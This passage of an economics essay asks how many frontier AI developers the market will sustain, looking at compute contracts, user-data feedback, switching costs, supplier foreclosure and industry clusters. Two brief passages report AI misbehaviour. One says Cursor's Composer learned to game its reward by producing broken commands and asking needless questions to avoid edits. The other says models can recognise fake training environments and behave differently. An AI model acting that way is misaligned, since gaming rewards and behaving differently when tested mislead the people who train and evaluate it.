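Smaller suppliers are in the opposite position. According to Patience, Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline for a lease. Another supplier, Nscale, still has to finance up to $44.6 billion of capacity. The unsecured bonds of a third, CoreWeave, yield around 15%, which means lenders see a serious risk that they won't be repaid. If these companies can't borrow, they can't build, and their customers won't get enough chips. A new developer without Anthropic's cash would have trouble getting both money and chips.

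### Renting from a rival

Developers can ease the shortage by renting capacity from one another. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deals have since grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

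Being able to rent out chips encourages developers to enter, because a failed model costs them less, but it also makes it easier to leave. A developer with spare chips has to consider whether its next model will earn more than the rent, and $37 billion a year is a lot to forgo. SpaceX has not stopped developing models so far, and it was planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, much more than it rented to Anthropic in Colossus 1.

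The tenant risks losing its compute. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, the first from January 2027 and the second from March, and Cape Fear Advisors points out that this could happen before replacement capacity is ready. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply Anthropic with compute, while owning shares in it, buying its models and competing with it. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs".

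Anthropic is leasing data centres that partners will build for its use. This makes it less dependent on rivals but brings back the fixed costs that short-term renting avoids. Rent on the first leases totals $125.2 billion over five years.

### What a bust would do

Anthropic has long contracts with its suppliers but not with most of its customers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. If demand fell, Anthropic's revenue would fall much faster than its costs.

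If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, the company would earn about $288 billion by the end of 2030, against $451.6 billion of commitments due in that period. Its September cash and credit, plus the roughly $81 billion raised in its November share sale, would cover the difference and leave about $64 billion for staff and everything else over more than four years. That would not be enough if Anthropic kept spending as it did in the third quarter, when costs other than compute came to over $7 billion. However, $213.8 billion of its commitments are conditional or can be cancelled. Amodei has also said that the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible, though no growth at all would presumably be worse than that.

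Wheeler wants regulators to act before such a bust lets the dominant companies absorb their rivals, as happened with the railways. After the American financial panic of 1893, companies with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of them into a few large systems. The track was still useful, and the buyers got it cheaply.

The AI companies most likely to survive a bust are those with another source of income. Three of these, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, would also be creditors. Anthropic owes them a total of at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the computing capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. A developer that couldn't pay might have to offer its suppliers shares or sell itself to one of them. If Google took over another frontier developer, there would be one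 fewer, but a takeover by Amazon might not change the number, because Amazon is not among the leading developers.

The record so far is only a weak test of Wheeler's argument, because all of it comes from a boom. tmychow writes that dozens of frontier developers have risen and fallen, but that count is too high, since several of the companies the essay mentions, such as Adept and Magic, were never close to the best models. The 2024 deals for staff and technology from Inflection, Adept and Character.ai were not formal takeovers. xAI became part of SpaceX, which gave it a richer parent and left the number of developers unchanged. None of the four leading developers that Korinek and Vipra listed in 2024 has closed or sold itself to another of the four.

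## Whether more users make a better model

The argument for a single developer rests on users as well as costs. The idea is that the developer with the most users pulls further ahead because of them. Narechania's point about early customer data is one version of this idea. Three mechanisms could produce this advantage, and they imply different numbers of firms.

| Mechanism | Why having many users helps | Likely effect on the number of firms |
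|---|---|---|
| Network effect | Each user benefits directly from the others | One firm, if the effect is strong and people use only one product |
| Data feedback | The firm learns from use and improves its product | Depends on how much data a firm needs before learning slows |
| Switching costs | Customers would lose time, money or stored information by leaving | Keeps existing firms in place and makes entry harder |

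Even strong network effects don't always leave a market with only one firm. Goldstein and Salib point out that TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube all exist despite Facebook's enormous user base, because each offers something different.

Suppose data from users improve a firm's product, but once a firm has a tenth of the market's data, more data add almost nothing. Ten equal firms could then have equally good products. If more data keep improving the product at any size, the largest firm stays ahead, and the others need another advantage to survive.

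Switching costs make it harder for new firms to enter a market, but they also let the firms already there charge their existing customers more. The higher margins help those firms cover their fixed costs, so switching costs can keep more firms in the market.

### When customer data give a lasting lead

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled two firms that learn from their customers. In each period the firms set prices, and all the customers choose the better offer. A customer values firm i's product at

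s_i + f_i(N_i),

where s_i is its value without any customer data, N_i is the number of periods in which the firm has served the market, and f_i is the value of what it has learned. Learning eventually stops adding value. Once both firms reach that point, the one with the higher total wins every period and earns the difference between the totals on each customer.

A firm with less data can still win if it makes better use of new data. Suppose an incumbent's product is worth $25 a month to customers, $5 of which comes from data it has already collected, and more data would add nothing. A newcomer's product is worth $18 a month now but would be worth $28 after a month of serving customers. Both firms have the same marginal cost. The incumbent can cut its price to cost, so the newcomer must sell at $7 below cost for the first month. After that, it earns $3 a month on each customer and recovers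 the $7 within three more months.

Who benefits from the learning also matters. Google Maps learns across users, since each driver's journey improves the traffic forecast for everyone, while a smart thermostat learns within users, since one household's preferences are a poor guide to another's. In Hagiu and Wright's model the same firm wins either way, but it makes less profit if it learns within users. Customers know that they will have more to lose by leaving later and that they would then benefit from a strong alternative, so the winner has to offer them a better price.

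A product that learns in both ways can have a genuine network effect. If assistants remember each user's habits and also improve for everyone as they gain users, a new user should choose the one others are likely to choose, because switching later would mean losing those memories. This can happen even if the assistants are free. In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright nevertheless consider data network effects usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

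The model is better at predicting which firm wins than how many survive. Its firms have no fixed costs, so the loser can stay in the market forever without customers and keep the winner's price down. An AI developer without customers would still have to pay for its next AI model, perhaps with money from another business.

Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, list the conditions under which data gives a company a lasting advantage. The data must greatly improve the product, keep improving it as use grows, and not go out of date quickly. Rivals must also be unable to get similar data elsewhere or copy the improvements. Speech recognition did not meet this last condition. The dictation program Dragon used to learn each customer's voice, but developers then used existing recordings to train software that worked for almost anyone, and many companies entered the market.

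### Evidence from search and retail

Search engines are a good place to test data feedback because every click shows which result someone wanted. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries using twelve amounts of data, from 0.1% to 100% of its records of past searches, and kept its algorithm unchanged. Assessors who didn't know where the results came from then rated the results for a sample of 493 queries on a seven-point scale. They also rated Google's and Bing's results.

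Cliqz, a small search engine that closed shortly after the experiment, needed only about 20% of its data to reach its best quality on popular queries, where its results were about as good as Google's. Its results for rare queries were much worse, and were still improving when it used all of its data. Each rare query came up only about once a week, but together they made up 74% of searches. A small search engine can therefore match Google on the most popular queries and still disappoint people on most of their searches.

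*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) measured the same relationship at Bing, a much larger engine. It followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and estimated how the share of people clicking the top result rose as searches accumulated. Each doubling of the data raised this click rate by roughly the same amount. Access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Google has about eight times Bing's share of the American desktop market, which is three doublings, so each doubling adds about 0.4 percentage points.

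Earlier studies found gains of a similar size. A study by He and colleagues found that going from 300 to 1,900 past searches raised the click rate by about 2 points, compared with the 1.5 that Allcott and colleagues' estimates imply. Schaefer and Sapi, using data from Yahoo, found a gain of 3 to 5 points between one search and 5,000, compared with the 6.1 that Allcott's estimates imply. They also found that a search engine learns faster when it has personal information about its users.

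The results from Cliqz and Bing are compatible. If each doubling of data improves quality by a fixed amount, an engine with a thousandth of the leader's data is about ten doublings behind, while one with an eighth is only three behind. Data feedback would then be a serious obstacle for a tiny entrant but a minor one for an established second or third firm.

For a market to tip, better quality must also attract enough new users. Suppose that when use rises by 1%, the resulting improvement attracts another g%. Those users generate more data, which attract more users, and the total gain is

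1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) per cent.

At g = 0.5, the loop doubles the original gain. At g = 1 or more, the gain keeps growing and the market tips. In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, feedback from data added about 1% to changes in market share, which corresponds to a g of about 0.01. They call this part of their work speculative. One reason for the low figure is that users seemed to care little about small differences in quality. When the experimenters reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, Bing's share fell by 3.4 points, too little to rule out chance.

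Retail forecasting also shows diminishing returns. Klein and colleagues report that Patrick Bajari and colleagues found Amazon's sales forecasts became more accurate with a longer sales history, but by less and less. Adding more products to the data barely improved the forecasts. A new retailer's disadvantage would therefore shrink over time, even if it never sold as many products as Amazon.

### What carries over to AI

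*Who will provide AI to the world?* (Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues, 2023) gives two conditions for strong data network effects in AI. A developer must learn from its users' interactions, and the improvement must come soon enough to attract more users. At the time, ChatGPT and Google's Bard received updates every few weeks, which the paper says might be too slow.

Some developers now update much faster. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from real coding sessions, converts people's reactions into rewards and trains the model on them. For Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The model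 also learned to cheat, sometimes producing broken commands to avoid a bad score or asking an unnecessary question to put off an edit.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a longer effort to improve chatbots that play characters. The developers produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after launch, and compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. Engagement rose over the series. But a developer could make its chatbots more engaging without improving their reasoning or getting closer to the frontier.

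Both cases show that developers can improve a model with data from users, but neither shows how much better the model would be with ten times as many users. To find out, someone would have to run an experiment like the one at Cliqz, keeping the model and training method the same and varying the amount of user data. Without such an experiment, we don't know at what point more user data adds little improvement to an AI model.

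A developer can also create a feedback loop without customers. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that learns to operate computers through their screens. Training starts with two initial datasets, and the latest version of the model then generates data for each new round by attempting tasks. The best attempts become examples to imitate, and the weaker ones go into an earlier stage of training that teaches broad knowledge. As the model improves, it produces better data for the next round. This supports Goldstein and Salib's view that environments built for training now matter more than user data, though the loop favours developers with enough compute to run many attempts.

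User data are most useful where people are hard to simulate. Cursor says it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Hagiu and Wright give an older example from x.ai, a meeting-scheduling company unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI. Its founder argued that Google's vast collection of emails and calendars contained nothing useful for this work, because no one in those records was replying to an AI agent. A developer with years of chat logs may similarly have little data on how people respond to agents that work for hours on their own.

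Even building training environments depends on knowing what users do. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that these environments have to resemble users' computers as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes recognize a fake one and behave differently. A developer with many customers knows better which environments to build, but it may need only a sample of their work.

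Rare tasks are the best reason to think user data could matter more in AI than these examples suggest. Hagiu and Wright note that a driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data, while most of its economic value comes from getting much closer to 100%. Similarly, as customers make more use of an agent that handles company payments, its accuracy could barely improve while its value to them still rises steeply.

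Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, also thinks that the usual focus on existing datasets misses much of the danger, because market power increasingly comes from control over how people will generate data and who will have access to it. On this view, the owner of the product where people do their work has the advantage. That owner may be a frontier developer or a company like Cursor, which could use the data to compete with the developers that supply its models.

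### How easily customers change developers

Programmers who use OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers, change models quickly. tmychow calculated in early 2025 that a model stayed among the five most used there for just over six weeks on average, with a median of three weeks. These figures overstate how often customers change developers, because moving from one version of Claude to the next also counts as a change. The leading model also varied by type of work, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead in programming and Gemini Flash 2.0 ahead in translation and legal work.

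Businesses with direct contracts are probably slower to switch suppliers, but suppliers' shares of this market have shifted too. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of business use of models through APIs, the connections that let other software call a model, rose from about 12% in 2023 to 32% in 2026. OpenAI had 25% and Google 20%. In a market growing this fast, new spending can change shares a lot even if few customers leave their supplier.

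Market shares also don't show how many businesses buy from several developers at once. Microsoft does, despite its close ties to OpenAI. In March 2026 it made Claude available for several kinds of work in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software. Other companies use software that sends each request to whichever model suits it, which makes it easy to add a second supplier. Buying from several developers weakens the market's tendency to concentrate on one, because a customer can give a newcomer some of its work without dropping its existing suppliers.

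Consumers seem to switch less often. tmychow compares ChatGPT to a search engine, which people choose once and then use out of habit. But an experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that this kind of habit can be weaker than it looks. They recruited 2,354 internet users, nearly all of whom used Google. When they asked people to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing. When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept using it afterwards without further payment.

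Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching itself took negligible effort. Many people had underestimated Bing because they had never used it, and 34% of users were too inattentive to change a default even if they would have preferred the alternative. Without these obstacles, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Giving Bing all of Google's data would leave the shares almost unchanged. If chatbots are similar, getting people to try a competitor would increase competition more than sharing conversation logs would.

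However, chatbots may become harder to leave than search engines because they can remember more. When an assistant learns about a user's projects, writing style and family commitments, this is within-user learning in Hagiu and Wright's sense, and a competitor would have to start from scratch. Companies face a similar obstacle to switching when they have connected a model to their databases, written instructions suited to its quirks and trained staff to supervise its agents. Xu and colleagues include this kind of experience in their model. A user who could export the memories, or a company that kept its instructions and records in its own software, would lose much less by leaving.

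Being the default hasn't been enough to keep customers so far. Microsoft has 450 million paid commercial seats for its office software, but Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026, according to Besanson.

### When a supplier competes with its customers

Many companies build applications on a frontier developer's model, and the developer may also sell a competing application. For example, Anthropic sells access to Claude to makers of coding tools and also sells Claude Code. Besanson uses a formal model to ask when such a developer would foreclose rival applications by giving them slower or less reliable service.

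Suppose the developer gives rival applications worse service, and 100,000 customers leave them. If the rivals had paid the developer $50 per customer for access, it loses $5 million in fees. If 60,000 of those customers move to the developer's own application and each brings in $120 a year after costs, it gains $7.2 million, so the worse service is profitable. If only 30,000 move, it gains $3.6 million, which is less than the fees it loses.

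In Besanson's model, the developer gives its own application better service than its rivals when

α × m × u × (1 − u + r) > p × ρ × η / q.

The left side is the gain from winning customers. It depends on how much the model's service matters to an application's quality (α), the developer's margin on its own application (m), that application's market share (u) and each rival's share (r). The right side is the loss of access fees. It rises with the fee (p), the likelihood that a rival enters (ρ) and how strongly entry responds to service quality (η), and falls with the quality rivals receive (q). A high access fee therefore makes sabotage less attractive.

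Besanson applies the model to April 2026 and ranks Google's and OpenAI's incentives as the strongest. Anthropic's incentive is weak in consumer chatbots, since most of its revenue comes from businesses, but stronger in coding. Besanson finds no public evidence that Anthropic was favouring Claude Code.

The numbers behind the ranking are unreliable. Besanson reports a gap of 0.27 for Google on a quality scale from 0 to 1. In the formula, the gap is the left side minus the right, divided by a cost parameter that Besanson sets to 1. With the published values for Google and its 20 rivals, the left side can't exceed 0.084 and the right side can't be less than 0.0375, so the largest possible gap is about 0.05. Besanson calls the figures illustrative, but they should at least follow from the formula.

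The reasoning about incentives doesn't depend on those figures. The same incentives could also lead a developer to disadvantage an application by having its assistant send users to the developer's own tools, or by keeping its best model for itself and selected partners. Anthropic initially gave about a dozen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which left out about 95% of its paying customers. Safety may justify withholding a model with dangerous abilities, however.

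A developer may offer good terms while other companies are building on its model, then make them worse once moving would be expensive. Besanson calls this "open early, closed late". The most the developer can take from a customer is roughly the cost of moving to another developer, so the danger is much smaller when several good models are available and applications can switch between them. Besanson's economic model has only one supplier, so it describes a market with a single frontier developer better than it describes the market in 2026.

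An experiment at a Chinese search engine gives some idea of how much losing a supplier can harm a product. The engine had been using search suggestions from the market leader. When researchers removed access to them for some users, clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6%, according to Klein and colleagues. An application that relies on a frontier model for nearly everything it does would presumably suffer much more from losing access to that model.

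Suppliers can also hurt applications through prices alone. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) show in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that per-use fees raise an application's running costs, while fixed access fees reduce the number and variety of applications. If a regulator limits only one kind of fee, the supplier can recover the money through the other.

Cursor has reduced its dependence on its model suppliers by training Composer, which it built by adapting an openly available model to how its customers work. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 did better on a coding index than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at their lower reasoning settings. In its fast mode, Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code running Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. User data therefore helped Cursor compete with its larger suppliers, but Cursor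 also needed a good open model to start from. If the developers of such models stopped releasing them, an application company would have to pay for a base model of its own or go back to buying from a competitor.

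## Whether being in the same place favours fewer developers

Frontier developers keep their researchers close together and put their chips wherever they can get power. Anthropic, for example, has its headquarters in San Francisco but rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, about 2,900 km away. Clustering could therefore affect the number of developers in two separate ways, through people and through machines.

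Older industries split up in a similar way. The economist Steven Klepper notes in *Silicon Valley* (2007), a comparison of Detroit and California, that Detroit-area carmakers accounted for 83% of American output in 1915, but the share made in Michigan peaked at 65% because the companies had built assembly plants around the country to save on transport costs.

### Detroit and Silicon Valley

The number of American carmakers collapsed as the industry clustered around Detroit, but the number of chipmakers did not collapse as theirs clustered in Silicon Valley. Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, traced the origins of 725 American car companies and studied 623 companies that began making integrated circuits. None of the first 69 carmakers started near Detroit. The first one there was Olds Motor Works, in 1901. Silicon Valley had no transistor makers before 1955, and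 its first notable one, Fairchild Semiconductor, opened in 1957.

| | Cars around Detroit | Chips in Silicon Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster's share of US output or sales | 0% in 1900, 85% in 1925 | 5% in 1960, 48% in 1980 |
| Producers in the whole country | 272 in 1909, 9 in 1941 | 154 in 1973, 210 in 1987 |
| HHI | about 2,500 in 1925 | about 900 in 1980 |
| Equal-sized equivalents | 4 firms | 11 firms |

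The last two rows are calculated from Klepper's market shares, with General Motors's brands counted as one company. The chip shares leave out companies such as IBM that made chips only for themselves, and the producer counts cover only integrated circuits.

Klepper argues that the number of US carmakers fell because early entrants had strong advantages, while the industry gathered in Detroit because four early firms did well there and their former employees founded other successful firms nearby (*The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*). If he is right, the industry would probably have shrunk to a few companies even if its firms had been scattered across the Midwest.

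Other industries support this reading. Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, studied four industries that went through a shakeout (a sharp fall in the number of firms after an early build-up): cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. Tyre makers had gathered around Akron, Ohio, but television makers spread out over time, so a shakeout can evidently happen with or without a cluster.

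American laser makers had a much later shakeout. Their number grew for about 35 years, then fell from 172 in 1996 to 87 in 2007. Customers had needed many kinds of laser that were poor substitutes for one another, and Buenstorf and Heinisch (2018) explain that the escalating research budgets that drive out weaker firms may not pay off in such small submarkets. Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper (2014), in *Latent submarket dynamics and industry evolution*, found that an industry's structure can change when one kind of product unites previously separate submarkets. A general-purpose AI model looks a lot like such a product, but this is only an analogy, and it concerns what customers buy rather than where firms are located.

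### How a cluster adds firms

Klepper defines a spin-off as a new company with at least one founder who has worked for another firm in the same industry. Spin-offs made up 48% of the car companies that started in the Detroit area and 15% of those elsewhere. Olds produced seven spin-offs during its short time as an independent company, and Fairchild produced 24 chip companies, including Intel and AMD.

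The founders usually left after a quarrel. Ransom Olds lost a dispute with his largest shareholder about how to organise production. Two senior Olds employees started another company when Olds dropped a small car they had championed. Fairchild's parent company knew little about semiconductors, and staff resented its reluctance to grant stock options. Some left to found Signetics and Amelco because Fairchild was slow to pursue integrated circuits.

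Spin-offs in these industries generally made something different from their parents, rather than just taking their customers and leaving the cluster no larger. Founders who left carmakers that were moving towards luxury models often built cheap cars. When Signetics and Amelco did well, Fairchild put more effort into integrated circuits and took 30% of that market. By 1980, four of Fairchild's spin-offs had 32% of American chip sales, while Fairchild itself had 7% and had never had more than 13%.

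Losing so many people still weakened Fairchild, and one of its spin-offs, National Semiconductor, bought it in 1987. Olds was no longer among the leading carmakers by 1910. So spin-offs added competitors but also helped remove the firms they came from.

### Whether the place itself helps

Klepper tested whether the cluster made firms stronger or just contained many firms that were strong from the start. In the theory behind the test, new firms differ in competence. A spin-off can be highly competent only if its parent was, and it stays in its parent's region because the founders know people there. One outstanding early firm is then enough to start a cluster, even if firms gain nothing from being near each other. If being near each other does help, every kind of firm in the cluster should survive longer than similar firms elsewhere.

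In any given year, carmakers in the Detroit area were about a third less likely to leave the industry than carmakers of the same age elsewhere. Once Klepper allowed for the firms' backgrounds, only spin-offs still had an advantage. Among Detroit's spin-offs of leading companies, the nine that started with the most capital were 87% less likely to leave, and another 24 that started with less were 43% less likely. Detroit's remaining spin-offs had no clear advantage over spin-offs elsewhere.

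The result for chipmakers was similar. Silicon Valley firms were 28% less likely to exit in a given year, but the gap vanished when Klepper accounted for spin-offs whose parents were among the twenty largest chipmakers. Silicon Valley had 22 of these spin-offs and the rest of the country had seven. After the same adjustment, a Silicon Valley firm still had more than twice the odds of reaching the top twenty by sales, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

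Location seemed to affect how often people left to start companies. Firms in Detroit produced spin-offs at nearly three times the rate of firms of similar standing elsewhere, and firms in Silicon Valley at about five times the rate (2.3 times without Fairchild). Klepper's possible reasons include the example set by successful colleagues, easier access to finance and the law on changing jobs.

Cabral, Wang and Xu (2011), in *The Determinants of Geographic Concentration of Industry*, fitted a model with both spin-offs and local benefits to the car industry's history and found, by contrast, that local benefits were the main force. The local economy and related industries mattered mostly because they helped new firms to start. The two accounts differ on why the industry concentrated in Detroit, but in both, a cluster leads to more entry. Neither gives a reason to think that a cluster by itself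 reduces the number of survivors.

A strong firm doesn't always produce a cluster around it. Texas Instruments, in Dallas, invented the integrated circuit at about the same time as Fairchild and consistently sold more chips. Klepper could trace only three spin-offs to the company, although the records outside California are less complete.

### Do ideas travel better over short distances?

Spin-offs are one way for know-how to move between firms, but researchers may also learn from people at nearby companies without anyone changing jobs. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) followed 109,846 inventors over time. The ten largest US clusters had 69% of the country's inventors in computer science and 77% in semiconductors. When inventors moved to a city with many others in the same field, the number and quality of their patents rose considerably.

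Comparing inventors with themselves before and after a move addresses the most obvious objection, that talented people choose to live in big clusters, but it doesn't entirely rule out the possibility that people move just when their careers are taking off. The implications for the number of AI developers depend on where the gain comes from. If researchers learn from people at other companies, a small developer in San Francisco gets some of the benefit of OpenAI's staff without employing them, whereas if they learn mainly from colleagues, the largest employer gets most of the benefit.

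Patent citations give more direct evidence on whether ideas cross from one firm to another, because a citation records earlier work that an invention relates to. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) found that patents were more likely to cite others from the same metropolitan area than the existing concentration of research would explain. The effect was strongest in the first citations a patent received, so nearby inventors may hear of an idea before distant ones do.

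The difficulty is working out what the existing concentration would explain. If half of all chip research happens in one city, about half of the citations to its chip patents would come from that city even if distance made no difference. Jaffe and colleagues therefore paired each citing patent with a control patent from the same period and technology that did not cite the original. The measure of local spillovers is

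share of citing patents from the original's area − share of control patents from that area.

If 12% of the citing patents and 8% of the controls came from the same city as the original, the local effect would be 4 percentage points.

Thompson and Fox-Kean objected in 2005 that the technology classes were too broad. A class might contain both a city's speciality and quite different inventions from elsewhere, so the controls would understate how concentrated the speciality was. When they used much narrower classes, the local effect within the United States disappeared.

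*Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2019) repeated both methods on far larger samples. For patents granted in 1976, it found no local effect within the country under the strictest matching, as Thompson and Fox-Kean had. For patents granted in 1986, 1996 and 2006, it found an effect at every level of matching, and the effect grew over time despite cheap communication. California was one of the states behind the increase.

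Kwon and colleagues mention contrary evidence from a study of economics and finance articles, which found that the benefit of working at a top American university declined between 1970 and 2001. Publishing habits affect how much location matters, and AI developers are somewhere between the two cases. They publish some research but keep many details of how they train frontier models secret. Patents record little of that knowledge, so patent studies can't measure how fast it moves between AI companies in San Francisco.

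### The freedom to leave

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining or founding a rival for some time after leaving. California courts don't enforce these agreements, and Klepper points out that Michigan courts didn't either after 1905, while the car industry was forming. So both clusters grew under laws that made it easy to leave and start a competitor.

Klepper cites evidence that non-compete agreements affect how many companies people start and how often employees change jobs. Some of the best evidence comes from Michigan, which began enforcing these agreements again in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old antitrust law. After that, inventors in Michigan changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states.

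A ban on non-compete agreements doesn't determine how many firms survive. Michigan had the same ban as California, and its car industry still ended up with three dominant companies. Employers also have other ways to discourage spin-offs. Intel's founders had seen what departures did to Fairchild, and they threatened trade-secret lawsuits whether or not any secrets were at stake.

tmychow argues that free movement could even reduce the number of AI developers. The comparison is with firms that trade on financial markets with their own money, which recruit many of the same kinds of people as AI companies. They use non-competes that can last three years, and they sue former employees who break confidentiality. Each firm can therefore keep its own profitable methods, and several survive side by side in different niches. California's AI companies can't protect their methods in this way, so the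 advantage goes to whichever has the most compute.

This is a good argument against expecting secret methods to support many specialised developers. But it leaves out that leaks also help newcomers, by weakening the skill barrier on which Amodei's forecast of three or four developers relies. Free movement should therefore make it easier to become a frontier developer and harder to stay one through ideas alone. The final number of developers would then depend mostly on how much compute the market can pay for.

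### Where AI developers came from

The sixteen developers on Artificial Analysis's chart can be sorted in roughly the way that Klepper sorted carmakers.

| Origin | Developers |
|---|---|
| Spin-off, with a founder from another AI developer | Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines |
| Existing business, or its head, moving into AI models | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, InclusionAI, Meta, Nvidia, Tencent, Xiaomi |
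| Other new company | Moonshot, Z.ai |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls. OpenAI counts as a spin-off because one of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI before starting xAI, now SpaceXAI, with researchers from Google DeepMind and other laboratories. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot's founder had worked on language models with Google researchers as a doctoral student, so the company started with some experience.

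Six of the sixteen developers are spin-offs, including two of the three that are clearly at the frontier. Anthropic's history is close to Klepper's pattern. Its founders left OpenAI after disagreements about the company's direction and set up in the same city in 2021, and Anthropic now has the highest-scoring model. Former OpenAI staff also started Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded. If nobody had left OpenAI, there would be one fewer frontier developer today and probably less competition for first place.

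Seven of the sixteen developers began or have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. Another seven are Chinese, and the other two are Mistral in Paris and Reflection in New York. Mistral's founders had worked for Meta and Google DeepMind in France, so they too started a company close to their old jobs. When a large developer opens a laboratory abroad, its staff may later leave to start a competitor there.

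China is the main evidence against the idea that a frontier developer has to be near San Francisco. None of the seven Chinese companies is a spin-off in the sense used in the table, yet Moonshot was only 12 points behind the leading model in October. Chinese developers also have their own clusters, with Moonshot, Xiaomi and Z.ai in Beijing and Alibaba, DeepSeek and InclusionAI in Hangzhou. They may benefit from being near one another, but they don't need American neighbours to stay close to the frontier. It is still unclear whether they could lead from China.

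London is more like Dallas. DeepMind started there in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It is still one of the world's strongest laboratories, but no other developer on the list has its headquarters in London. British courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete, and DeepMind has reportedly held some staff to non-competes of up to a year. These may have discouraged spin-offs, but one city is far too little evidence to show that they did.

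Klepper could compare hundreds of firms that failed with hundreds that lasted, but sixteen AI developers, most still in business, are too few for the same test. Analogy with cars and chips is therefore the basis for the claims that starting near OpenAI helps a company survive and that California's law keeps up the number of frontier developers. The founders' career histories are evidence from AI itself, but they show only where entrants came from.

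### Outbidding the neighbours

Founders can recruit more easily when developers are within a short commute of each other, but larger rivals can also hire those founders back more easily. Suppose a researcher finds a way to save 2% of a developer's research compute. The saving is worth $500 million a year to a developer that spends $25 billion a year on that compute, and $4 million to one that spends $200 million. The larger developer can therefore offer the researcher far more, and in a cluster the researcher can accept without moving house.

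Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta in October 2025, and two more returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The company has kept going, unlike Inflection, which stopped competing at the frontier after Microsoft hired most of its staff. But Microsoft could have hired those people from another city too. Being close makes poaching easier, but it is worthwhile because some developers have larger budgets than others.

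The evidence that clustering of staff brings in new developers is considerably stronger than the evidence that it reduces the number that survive. Clustering probably also makes the leading group less stable, because the staff who could displace a leader already work in the same place.

### Why chips work best side by side

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to stay synchronised. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes different data and calculates how to adjust every parameter. The groups then average their adjustments before any group starts the next step.

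Two sites training a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters would have to exchange 2 terabytes at every step if the adjustment to each parameter takes two bytes. Over a link that carries 1 terabit a second, this would take 16 seconds. If the calculations for each step take 20 seconds and the chips wait for each exchange to finish, they would be idle 44% of the time. A link ten times as fast would reduce this to about 7%.

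Distance causes a delay that faster links don't remove. One chip can't hold a large model, so the chips within a group divide up the work and pass intermediate results to each other. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre. If a step needs 1,000 transfers over that distance, one after another, the delay adds 5 seconds. Developers therefore keep each group inside one site and send only the averaged adjustments between sites.

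They can also average less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which groups train separately for many steps before combining their results. On small models, eight groups did about as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the example above, one exchange every 500 steps would take less than 0.2% of the time. These results don't guarantee that the method works equally well at the frontier.

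Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts at practice problems, and each site can do this separately before sending back the results.

Developers already train single models across multiple sites. Google used several data centres for Gemini Ultra in 2023, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5. In 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network joining new AI data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia, roughly 1,000 km apart.

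### What one site can power

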